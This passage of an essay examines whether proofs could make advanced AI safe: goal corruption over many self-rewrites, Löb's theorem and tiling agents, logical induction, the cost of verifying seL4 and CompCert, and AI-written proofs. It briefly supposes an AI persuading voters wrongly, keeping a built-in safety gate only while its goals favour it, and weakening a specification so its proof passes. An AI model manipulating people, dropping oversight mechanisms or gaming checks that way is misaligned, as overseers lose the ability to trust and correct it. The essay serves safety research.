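Some of the narrow programme would still require proofs about human behaviour. Omohundro's list of what he wanted to prove begins with software that has no security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack and hardware that does not leak, but it also includes social mechanisms that are not vulnerable to manipulation. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it.

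Dai put a similar question to Omohundro in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. Omohundro agreed that the philosophical problems were real but proposed leaving them for later and starting with exact rules for things like voting and prediction markets. Dai thought this was much more feasible but much less ambitious, and noted that cryptographers had needed decades to define far simpler ideas. A proof that a voting system counts every ballot correctly would be worth having, but it would still hold if an AI had persuaded every voter to make the wrong choice.

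## Proofs about an AI that rewrites itself

The heater's program stays the same after someone proves it safe, and so do the checker and the specification in Dalrymple's power grid. But Yudkowsky expected a general AI to rewrite itself, perhaps a billion times. A proof about the first version would be of little use unless it also covered later versions.

### How small risks add up

In his 2013 reply to Fox and Sotala, Yudkowsky objected to any design with a "conditionally independent" chance of corrupting the AI's goals at each rewrite, meaning that the next rewrite is just as risky however well the earlier ones went. With a risk of *p* per rewrite, the chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ that the goals survive *n* rewrites is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Over a billion rewrites, the goals have a 37 per cent chance of surviving if the risk is one in a billion per rewrite, and about one in 10⁴³⁴ if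 it is one in a million. To raise the chance of survival to 99 per cent, the team would have to reduce *p* to about one in 100 billion. Testers would need to watch some 300 billion rewrites without a failure to have good evidence of that.

Yudkowsky did not explain where the billion came from, and some of his other remarks suggest a smaller number. At the October 2013 meeting, according to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, he distinguished self-modification, which changes code, from learning something new within a fixed set of algorithms. An AI could learn a billion facts without modifying itself once. He was fairly relaxed about parts that only supply beliefs or suggestions. For example, he would accept a learned vision system, or any program that searches for proofs, as long as a checker tests each proof and the program cannot break out and attack the rest of the AI. He worried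 about the code that chooses actions, especially the action of rewriting. If only a thousand rewrites touch that code, a risk of one in 100,000 each time gives a 99 per cent chance of survival.

The risk may also change from one rewrite to the next. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that rewrite *i* corrupts the goals when all the earlier ones went well. The chance of surviving them all is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

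If every *p*ᵢ is below 1, this product approaches zero only when the sum of the risks grows without limit. Suppose the first rewrite has a 1 per cent risk, and the risk halves with each later rewrite because the AI gets better at checking its work. The risks then add up to 2 per cent, so the goals have at least a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Halving the risk every time is optimistic, though, because a more complicated AI may also be harder to check.

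Some risks apply to all the rewrites together. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the design rests on a mistake that ruins the AI's goals at the first rewrite, and that nothing else ever goes wrong. The chance of success is then 60 per cent, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a billion times. Doubts about a proof are mostly of this kind. If the axioms or the definition of "goal" are wrong, they are wrong for every rewrite, so the team has to count that risk only once. Proof is attractive because it replaces a billion small risks with one shared risk, although that risk may be large.

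Hardware faults can still happen at any rewrite, but engineers know how to make them rare. Suppose three machines check each proof and at least two must approve it. If each machine wrongly approves a bad rewrite one time in a billion, and their faults are independent, two or more will do so about three times in 10¹⁸. Over a billion rewrites, the total risk is about three in a billion.

Repairing the goals after an error is harder. A check that catches 99.9 per cent of corrupted rewrites reduces the risk per rewrite from one in a million to one in a billion, but over a billion rewrites that brings the chance of survival back only to 37 per cent. The AI could do better by comparing its goals with a stored copy, which would catch almost any accidental change to the file. But what the goals mean also depends on the rest of the AI. If the goal is to keep patients healthy and a rewrite changes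 what the AI counts as a patient, the file will still match the copy, but the AI will behave differently. This is why Yudkowsky expected most of the work to go into the rest of the AI.

Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how fragile a mind is. He pointed out that the brain has no small core that makes every decision, and that if someone cuts out one part, the rest keeps working. Yudkowsky answered that people hardly modify themselves. He gave humans about 2 on a scale from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligence, and Steinhardt accepted that as a score for self-modification. So although the brain is good evidence that a mind can survive damage, it is poor evidence that a mind can survive having its decision-making code replaced repeatedly.

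### Löb's theorem

An AI could avoid adding a new risk with each rewrite by making only the changes it can prove safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Arithmetic can express □P, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. Löb's theorem is:

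if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") only when T can already prove P. This is surprising because anyone who relies on arithmetic believes □P → P for every P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it would also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore cannot prove even that much about its own reliability.

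The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that T has no proof of P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. If T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
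4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

To see why this is a problem for a self-modifying AI, suppose that an AI called A runs the heater and acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A has designed a faster version, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system T. A cannot list everything B will do, because working that out in advance would make B unnecessary. It has to argue more generally:

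1. B will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. So everything B does is safe.

A can establish line 1 by examining B's code. But line 2 is □P → P, where P is "*b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only for actions that T already proves safe. So A would have to find a safety proof for every action B might take, which is the work it was meant to leave to B. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even though B follows the same rule as A. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove it, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

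A could use a stronger system than B. Let T₁ be T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An AI that reasons in T₁ can prove line 2 for a successor that reasons in T. But T₁ cannot prove that whatever T₁ proves is true, so each successor needs a weaker system than the AI that built it. An AI that starts with 100 extra layers of axioms can rewrite itself 100 times this way, and the last version cannot approve another successor like itself. The team could start with a billion layers, but each version would still be able to prove a little less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to make the AI more intelligent.

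People can avoid this problem more easily than the AI can. In set theory, which is stronger than arithmetic, mathematicians can prove that every theorem of arithmetic is true. If T is arithmetic, a team could use set theory to prove once that every version following the rule takes only safe actions, however many there are. The team could then permit the AI, by design, to install any new version that keeps the same rule and the same T. This is close to the fixed gate in the plans of Dalrymple and colleagues.

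This is a good solution for a heater or a grid controller. But the gate can never improve, and the AI keeps it because the programmers built it in, even though the AI cannot justify it by its own standard of proof. The institute had in mind an AI that would redesign all of itself. Such an AI would keep the gate, like Yudkowsky's tripwire, only as long as its goals favoured doing so.

### What the tiling agents achieve

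In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. If each version approves the next, the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle and showed that technical methods can avoid it.

One method puts an unspecified number into the axioms. Each version trusts the next one with that number reduced by one, and the safety argument works whatever the number is. Every version can therefore use the same rules, and no rewrite is known to be the last. The construction is ingenious, but it doesn't explain why an agent should trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzles as only partly solved.

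An AI that trusted everything its later versions proved could reach false conclusions. Suppose an AI has to press a button, but can do it on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and doesn't press it. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no version ever presses the button, even though each has proved that it will be pressed. Researchers at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox. A deadline would prevent it, but an AI meant to look after the future indefinitely may not have one.

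These results mostly apply to agents in simple environments. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their method to partly unknown but deterministic environments. They had only a crude version for environments that involve chance, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. A real AI would have to reason with probabilities nearly all the time.

### Replacing certainty with probability

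In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski published a related theorem showing that an expressive language cannot contain its own definition of truth. If it did, someone could write the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. Logicians usually respond by discussing the language's truth in a richer language, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. The richer language needs a still richer one above it, as with the layers of axioms. Leaving sentences undefined also affects many ordinary statements when a system reasons about itself.

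Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found another way out at a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth, but it can contain its own probabilities. If P(φ) is the probability the system gives to a sentence φ, their central condition is:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

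So the system is certain of any range that its own probability lies strictly inside.

To see how this avoids a contradiction, let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 40 per cent". If the system gave G a probability of 20 per cent, it would have to give 100 per cent to the claim that G's probability is less than 40 per cent. That claim is G itself, so G's probability would be 100 per cent. If the system gave G 60 per cent, it would have to treat G as certainly false, and G's probability would be zero. Only exactly 40 per cent is consistent. The system can assess its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. It therefore treats it as certain that G's probability lies between 39.999 and 40.001 per cent, but gives a 40 per cent chance to its being just under 40.

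This limitation matters little, since computers rarely need exact equality between measured quantities. However, the theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them. The draft also didn't include a worked example of an AI that uses them to approve a successor. Because the draft was public, it received a check that a secret project would have lacked. Soon after it appeared, a reader pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as written, because one symbol was missing a prime mark. The proof was sound and established the stronger statement that the researchers had intended.

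*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, though for a somewhat different problem. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps improving those probabilities, even for statements it has not had time to prove or disprove, including statements about long computations and about its own probabilities.

"Logical Induction" describes the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The paper's criterion is roughly that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

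Suppose the market sells shares in a series of claims for 50 cents each, where each claim is that a different, very distant digit of π is 7. If the digits are as random as they look, about one claim in ten is true. A trader who sells one share of each claim receives 50 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 claims the trader is about $400 ahead, and the profits keep growing. The criterion rules out such unlimited profits, so the price has to move towards 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits.

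Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it learns that a later version will give a claim at least a 90 per cent chance, it gives the claim about that much itself. This is close to what A wanted to do with B's conclusions, except that the algorithm relies on high probability instead of proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by the same five researchers, presents an algorithm's strong trust in its own reasoning as one of several results that follow from the trading criterion alone.

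This is probably the best result from the work on self-trust, but it doesn't yet give the small team what it needed. Many of the guarantees concern what happens as time goes on without limit, so the team can't use them to determine how reliable the beliefs will be when the AI first rewrites itself. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, the result covers trust in beliefs, but an AI that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's decisions.

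Replacing proof with probability could also bring back the problem that made Yudkowsky want proof. An AI that approves each successor when it is 99.9999 per cent sure may be taking a one-in-a-million risk every time. At the 2013 meeting, he hoped for something like a theorem showing that each rewrite could be expected to improve the AI's reasoning without adding a new chance of error. Logical induction does not provide one.

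### A theorem about decisions

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that an agent reasoning probabilistically would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some proofs that it would, under strong assumptions. In that paper, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to change it when given the chance.

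Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

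½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

After the coin lands heads, most decision theories recommend keeping the $10. An agent that follows one of them would want to rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the results depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on how its code works. For any plan that includes a rewrite, another plan then produces the same behaviour without one and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already chosen everything does not have to trust a later version of itself.

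A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time and doesn't know exactly what its later versions will choose, so it can get into trouble by failing to coordinate with them. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red button and a green one, and then choose again after someone has erased its memory of the first choice. It wins $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will pick red with probability *q*, red is worth 5*q* dollars and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is above two-thirds, even though choosing green both times would win more, so this agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

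The theorem for the more realistic agent therefore has to assume that such traps do not arise, that each rewrite changes only one decision, and that no rewrite forces another. The agent need not know which choice a later version will make, but it must rate that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. With these and a few other assumptions, they prove that the agent does not strictly prefer any rewrite to the best alternative.

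That improves on the simpler theorem, because the agent reasons about how its later versions decide. But the model assumes that each rewrite does exactly what the agent intended, so the *p* in Yudkowsky's formula is zero by assumption. The theorem is about whether the agent would want to change its rules. An agent that wants to keep them could still lose them through a programming error.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Another is that the agent must consider every set of beliefs it might later hold. At any given time, a full description of one such set is far longer than any sentence the logical inductor has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed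 a modification that deals with the length problem, but the rest of the plan is mostly conjecture.

### Whether this is how AI improves

Developers improve today's leading AI systems by training a new neural network, often with data, programs and ratings from older ones, then testing it and deciding whether to release it. The older network does not prove things about its own code or search for a proof that the new one is safe. A theory of self-rewriting agents could therefore be correct without describing how AI systems are improved. Steinhardt made a milder version of this complaint in 2013, when he disagreed that AI researchers generally recognised reflection, an AI's reasoning about itself, as an important problem.

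If each new generation of network has a 1 per cent risk of going wrong, the chance that twenty generations all go well is 82 per cent. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion does not apply. People can also stop between generations, examine the new network and go back to the old one. However, training a new network is a much larger change than editing a few lines of code, so the risk may be higher. At 10 per cent each time, the chance that all twenty go well is only 12 per cent. Going back helps only if someone notices the fault, which is less likely when the older networks write the tests and inspect the results.

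The main reply to the objection is that somebody still has to trust each new system, whoever builds it. Demski and colleagues apply their definition of trust to people as well as to successive versions of an AI. By this definition, people can trust an AI if they would have no reason to wish it were different, and an AI can trust people if it is content to let them switch it off or change it. The definition applies whether or not the AI edits its own code. The more of the training AI systems do themselves, the more it matters whether they would build successors with the goals people intended.

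This reply shows that the question is still relevant, but the existing theorems still do not apply to today's systems. The theorem for the more realistic agent requires it to know its own decision rule, and nobody can write down the rule that a trained network follows. Yudkowsky also hoped to separate the parts of an AI that form beliefs from the parts that choose actions, so that only the parts that choose actions would need to be rigorous. In a language model that acts as an agent, one network does both. A small team that designed its AI from theory, as the institute intended, could apply a better tiling theorem, but a team that trained a network would first need something precise to prove about it.

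## How much labour verified software takes

With a better theory of self-modification, the small team would still have to write a program and a proof about that program. A few groups have completed machine-checked proofs about software that people can use, and they recorded how much labour this took in *person-years*, the work one person does in a year.

### A kernel, a compiler and a spacecraft

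The *kernel* of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel with 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of lower-level assembly code. They proved that the C code does only what its specification allows. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20.

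The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language it could translate automatically into logic, and proved that the prototype obeyed an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. It then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, for speed, and proved that the C code did nothing the prototype would not do. Together the two proofs show that the C code obeys the specification. They imply, for example, that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, provided that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code all work.

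Most of the labour in the first stage went into *invariants*, statements that remain true whatever the program does. Suppose the kernel keeps a list of waiting programs, in which each entry points forward to the next one and back to the previous one. The two sets of pointers must always agree. To prove that they do, the team had to check the code that edits the list and also show that no other part of the kernel overwrites a pointer by accident. The team proved more than 150 invariants.

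Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, date the design and proof of seL4 from April 2005 to July 2009. The 20 person-years spent over that period equal about five people working full time. General tools and libraries took 9 of those person-years, and seL4 itself took 11. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years.

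Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. The verifiers then found 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker.

The second precedent is a *compiler*, which translates a program from the language people write into the instructions a processor runs. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the original program may not hold for the translated one. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. In simplified form, its theorem about a program *S* and its translation *C* is:

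if *S* has behaviour *B*, and *B* is not an error, then *C* has behaviour *B*.

The theorem applies only when CompCert produces a translation. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too, so people need ordinary testing to find out whether CompCert is useful.

Leroy saved labour by not proving that some of the hardest steps were correct. For example, a processor calculates with values held in a few fast slots called registers, and the compiler must ensure that two values needed at the same time don't share one. Finding a good arrangement takes a complicated search, so Leroy left it to unverified code and wrote a small verified program that checks the result for clashes. If the check fails, CompCert stops. In Dalrymple's power grid example, unverified code also does the search and a verified program checks the result.

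CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, of which 14 per cent are the compiler and 76 per cent proof. Leroy thanks seven contributors. A small set of test programs ran 12 per cent slower when compiled with CompCert than with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimisation. By 2011, the project had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011).

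The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software relied more on careful procedure than on proof. *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 magazine article by Fishman, describes 260 people who maintained 420,000 lines of code on a budget of $35 million a year. The last three versions had one error each, while Fishman estimates 5,000 errors for commercial software of the same complexity.

About a third of the work on the Shuttle's software came before anyone wrote any code. Adding satellite navigation changed only 6,366 lines, but the specification for the change ran to 2,500 pages. One team wrote the code, and another team with a different boss tried to find faults in it. The group had recorded every error for almost 20 years and used that record to predict how many a new version should contain. If the group found too few, it kept working until the count matched the prediction. When a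 rounding error stopped the robot arm during training, the group searched the rest of the program for similar calculations. It found eight, one of which could have interrupted communication through the main antenna.

Muehlhauser wanted "superhero mathematicians" for the Friendly AI team. The Shuttle group deliberately had no star programmers, and its manager agreed that the process stifled creativity. That process is good for maintaining a program whose purpose was settled years ago, but it is probably a bad way to discover a theory of AI.

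The group also had a safeguard in case its code was wrong. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes four computers running identical software, with a backup system that no flight had needed. The four computers protect the crew if one breaks, but they all share the same programming errors. According to Fishman, a fifth computer therefore ran different software.

The Shuttle group's budget comes to about $83 a line every year, while the 2014 paper puts seL4 at $362 a line for the kernel and its correctness proof together. After four or five years, the Shuttle group's reliance on procedure instead of proof had cost more per line. The comparison is rough, since the Shuttle group was also adding features and the dollars come from different decades. The 2009 paper had compared seL4 with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for software with a high security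 certificate. A footnote five years later called that figure "an embarrassing typo" and corrected it to $1,000.

### From 8,700 lines to a million

The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 2.3 person-years per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,300 person-years, or 230 years for a team of ten. This estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

| What the rate includes | Person-years per 1,000 lines | Years for ten people to verify a million lines |
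|---|---|---|
| seL4's correctness, security, speed and binary proofs (27 person-years) | 3.1 | 310 |
| seL4's correctness proof with its tools (20) | 2.3 | 230 |
| seL4's correctness proof without the tools (11) | 1.3 | 126 |
| A second kernel, as estimated in 2009 (6) | 0.7 | 69 |
| CompCert in 2009, including the compiler itself (3) | 0.5 | 51 |

The last row includes only the roughly 5,900 lines that make up the compiler. Lines of Coq and lines of C aren't directly comparable, so that row is only a rough guide. The figures in the seL4 rows are slightly too low, because Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified.

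All these figures may be much too high, because a team does not have to verify everything. A verified kernel can stop an unverified program from changing memory it has no right to change, so a team can leave much of the system unverified if it is willing to let those parts fail. Later proofs can also build on earlier ones. Once the seL4 team had proved that the C code follows its short specification, it could prove new properties about the specification alone. The proof that programs cannot exceed their rights over memory took 7.4 person-months. The team estimated that proving this directly about the C code would have taken about ten times as much work.

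On the other hand, seL4 was unusually well suited to verification because its designers planned for it from the start. They kept it to a single processor, mostly prevented events from interrupting it, and moved the code that controls devices out of the kernel. Klein and colleagues describe proofs about programs that run in parallel as "much harder than proofs about sequential programs". The software that trains and runs a large AI runs in parallel on thousands of processors.

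The number of facts to prove can also grow faster than the program. If a program has 500 functions and 150 invariants, and every function must preserve every invariant, there are 75,000 facts to prove. With ten times as many functions and ten times as many invariants, there are a hundred times as many facts, or 7.5 million. Most of these are trivial to prove in a well-designed program, because a function can't break an invariant about data it never touches, but designing the program that way takes work.

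When people change a verified program, they also have to re-verify it. Small improvements to seL4's speed took little work to re-verify. But when the team added a new way of replying to messages, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, because the change broke assumptions all over the kernel. If a similar change to a million-line program took the same share of 2,300 person-years, ten people would need 39 years to repair the proof. A team building the first general AI would probably change its design more often than a team building a kernel, because what a kernel has to do was already well understood.

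The 230-year figure is therefore not a forecast, but it does show that ten people could not verify a large AI system by hand. Even at CompCert's rate, the work would take them half a century. They would have to keep the verified part small or get something else to do most of the proving.

### Ten people or a thousand

A thousand people could do 2,300 person-years of work in a little over two years if they lost no time to coordination. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that they would lose a great deal. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people have

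*n*(*n* − 1)/2

paths of communication, or 499,500 for a thousand people against the small team's 45. Suppose each pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week. A member of the small team then spends a little over two hours a week on this. A member of the large team would need about 250 hours, and there are only 168 in a week.

Large organisations cope by not having everyone talk to everyone. If the thousand people split into 100 groups of ten, and one person in each group deals with the other groups, the number of paths falls to

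100 × 45 + 4,950 = 9,450,

or about 2 per cent of the original number. Written specifications also replace a lot of conversation. The Shuttle group's 260 people form 33,670 pairs, but they had 40,000 pages of specifications to consult.

Formal specifications should help even more. Someone proving a fact about one part of a program needs to know only what the other parts guarantee, and the proof assistant will report an error if the parts don't fit together. So Brooks's count seems a weaker argument for a small team in verification than in ordinary programming. It matters more earlier, while people are still arguing about what the specification should be.

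A small team might not understand the whole of its own proof. The seL4 proof runs to 200,000 lines, and no one on the seL4 team could keep all of it in mind. They relied on the proof assistant to check whether it was correct.

### Where verified systems still failed

Testers later checked CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. When the results differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. By early 2011 the testers had reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and they had found bugs in every compiler they tried.

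One of CompCert's bugs involved a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The test is always true, but the translated program evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in unverified code that prepares a program for the verified stages. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. Leroy had listed both the unverified code and the formal descriptions among what users still had to trust.

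The testers found no such errors in the verified stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part. They also spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations from the version of CompCert then in development, and found none. This is impressive evidence that proof works, because the testers were good at finding bugs and had a strong reason to find one.

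Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a *distributed system*, several computers work together over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data. They follow a protocol, a set of rules meant to keep the copies consistent even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

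Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because the shim could only handle requests that arrived whole. In the same system, a client could hide a second command inside a request, and the server would carry it out and then return the wrong data to later requests. Another system relied on the network never losing or repeating a message, but sent its messages by a method that allows both.

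Two bugs were in the specifications and three in the verification tools. One specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could take effect twice. Two of the tool bugs were worse because they could make the tools approve an incorrect program.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues say, but CompCert's bugs follow the same pattern. The proofs held, and the failures occurred where the verified code connected to the rest of the system. In the distributed systems, this interface code was only a few hundred lines long, which is not much for a small team to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these interfaces that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

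However, the developers had fixed only two of the bugs before outsiders reported the others. The outsiders could find them because they had the code. A team that kept its work secret, as the Singularity Institute considered doing, would have to find its wrong assumptions itself.

### What AI changes

*Vericoding* means having an AI write a program from a formal specification, along with whatever a proof checker needs to verify that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports language models' success rates as 82 per cent in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, the figures Tegmark reported, and 44 per cent in Rust (with a verification tool called Verus).

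A small example shows what a model has to find. The specification asks for a program that takes a whole number *n*, zero or more, and returns *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The program starts with *i* = 0 and *total* = 0. While *i* is less than *n*, it adds 1 to *i* and then adds *i* to *total*. Running it for a few values of *n* suggests that it works. To prove it for every *n*, the model needs an invariant:

*total* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

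This is true at the start, when both sides are 0. If it is true before a pass through the loop, the pass adds *i* + 1 to the total, and

*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2,

which is the same statement with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. When the loop ends, *i* equals *n*, so the total is correct.

Dafny does most of this algebra automatically once someone supplies the invariant. In Lean, a model usually has to write out more of the steps, which probably explains part of the difference in scores.

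Even a success rate of 27 per cent is useful, because the checker rejects the failures. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.73¹⁰) of producing at least one valid answer. In practice, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, which lowers that chance. The failures use only computer time and do not accumulate, unlike the corrupted rewrites that worried Yudkowsky.

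The benchmark's tasks are separate problems, but much of the labour in seL4 came from the connections between parts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, which asks a model to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing body of code. That task is closer to the work the seL4 team had to do each time somebody changed the kernel. A high score on separate tasks is encouraging but doesn't show that a model could maintain 150 invariants across a whole program.

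Code can meanwhile be produced very quickly. Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of 535,496 lines, reported in July 2026, took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. At seL4's rate, a proof about one day's output would take 112 person-years. Sumner's port was not a proof. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system, so people can check the new version by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. They can't do this for a new program, and a port can preserve the old version's mistakes.

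AI is also getting much better at proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematics differs from software in that mathematicians usually agree on their definitions before they start proving things. Still, a model that can prove new theorems can probably learn to do much of the repetitive work in a proof like seL4's. It would be a mistake to plan on people still writing such proofs by hand in a few years.

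### Writing and checking the specification

If AI did all the proving, a project like seL4 would still need 2.2 person-years to design and write the program and about half a person-year to prepare its specifications. At that rate, a million lines would take ten people 31 years. If AI also wrote the program, people would only have to write the abstract specification. The seL4 team spent four person-months on theirs, so at the same rate a small team of ten could write one for a million-line program in a little under four years.

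The team spent four person-months developing the specification, and it learned a lot about what the specification should say while working on the proof. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the version derived from the prototype. About half of these changes related to mistakes in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

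An AI that fails to find a proof may propose changing the specification, and someone has to judge whether each change corrects a mistake or only makes the proof easier. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. If the AI drops the requirement that the result be in the list, the proof gets easier, but a program that returns the largest number plus one will pass. That change is easy to spot in a two-line specification. At seL4's rate, a million lines of code would involve about 34,000 changes to the abstract specification, or 3,400 for each of ten people to judge.

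Some gaps are hard to see even in a short specification. Klein and colleagues (2014) describe a specification that allows a variable to be either 0 or 1. A program that reads a secret, also 0 or 1, and sets the variable to the opposite value meets this specification, but anyone who can read the variable can work out the secret.

The seL4 team met the same kind of problem when it set out to prove that the kernel keeps information secret. The original code for deciding which program runs next allowed the choice to depend on what other programs were doing, so a program could learn something about the others from when its own turn came. The kernel's existing correctness proof was complete and had no errors, but it did not cover this kind of leak. The team switched to a fixed rota for groups of programs and revised the specification. The whole effort took 40.7 person-months, ten times as long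 as writing the first specification. The new proof still barely covers leaks through timing, because the formal models do not describe time.

These specialists had worked on the kernel for years, and some of the leaks they found surprised them. A team that asks AI for a proof of something the team understands less well should expect to miss more. It could have other AI systems look for gaps, or try to prove consequences that should follow from the specification and see which ones fail. These methods would probably catch the missing condition in the example of the largest number. They are less likely to help when nobody has thought of the property, as with time in seL4.

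Reading also takes time. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 2,000 working days, or about nine years, to read the Shuttle's 40,000 pages of specifications once. Ten people could divide the pages and finish in under a year, but then no one would have read them all, and the team would lose the supposed advantage of being small, that every member could know the entire design.

Ten people with good AI tools could probably specify and check a new kernel, or the program that decides whether a plan has a valid proof. Both are short, and engineers largely agree on what they should do. Nobody has written a specification for a general AI, and people disagree about what it should contain, so the four person-months spent on seL4's specification are no guide to how long it would take.

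## Proofs about trained neural networks

At the October 2013 meeting, Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if nobody could prove much about it. He imagined that Google had built one roughly as good as the human visual cortex and sold it to anyone who wanted to fly a plane or steer a robot. The system would learn statistically, like a neural network, and nobody would know exactly what happened inside it.

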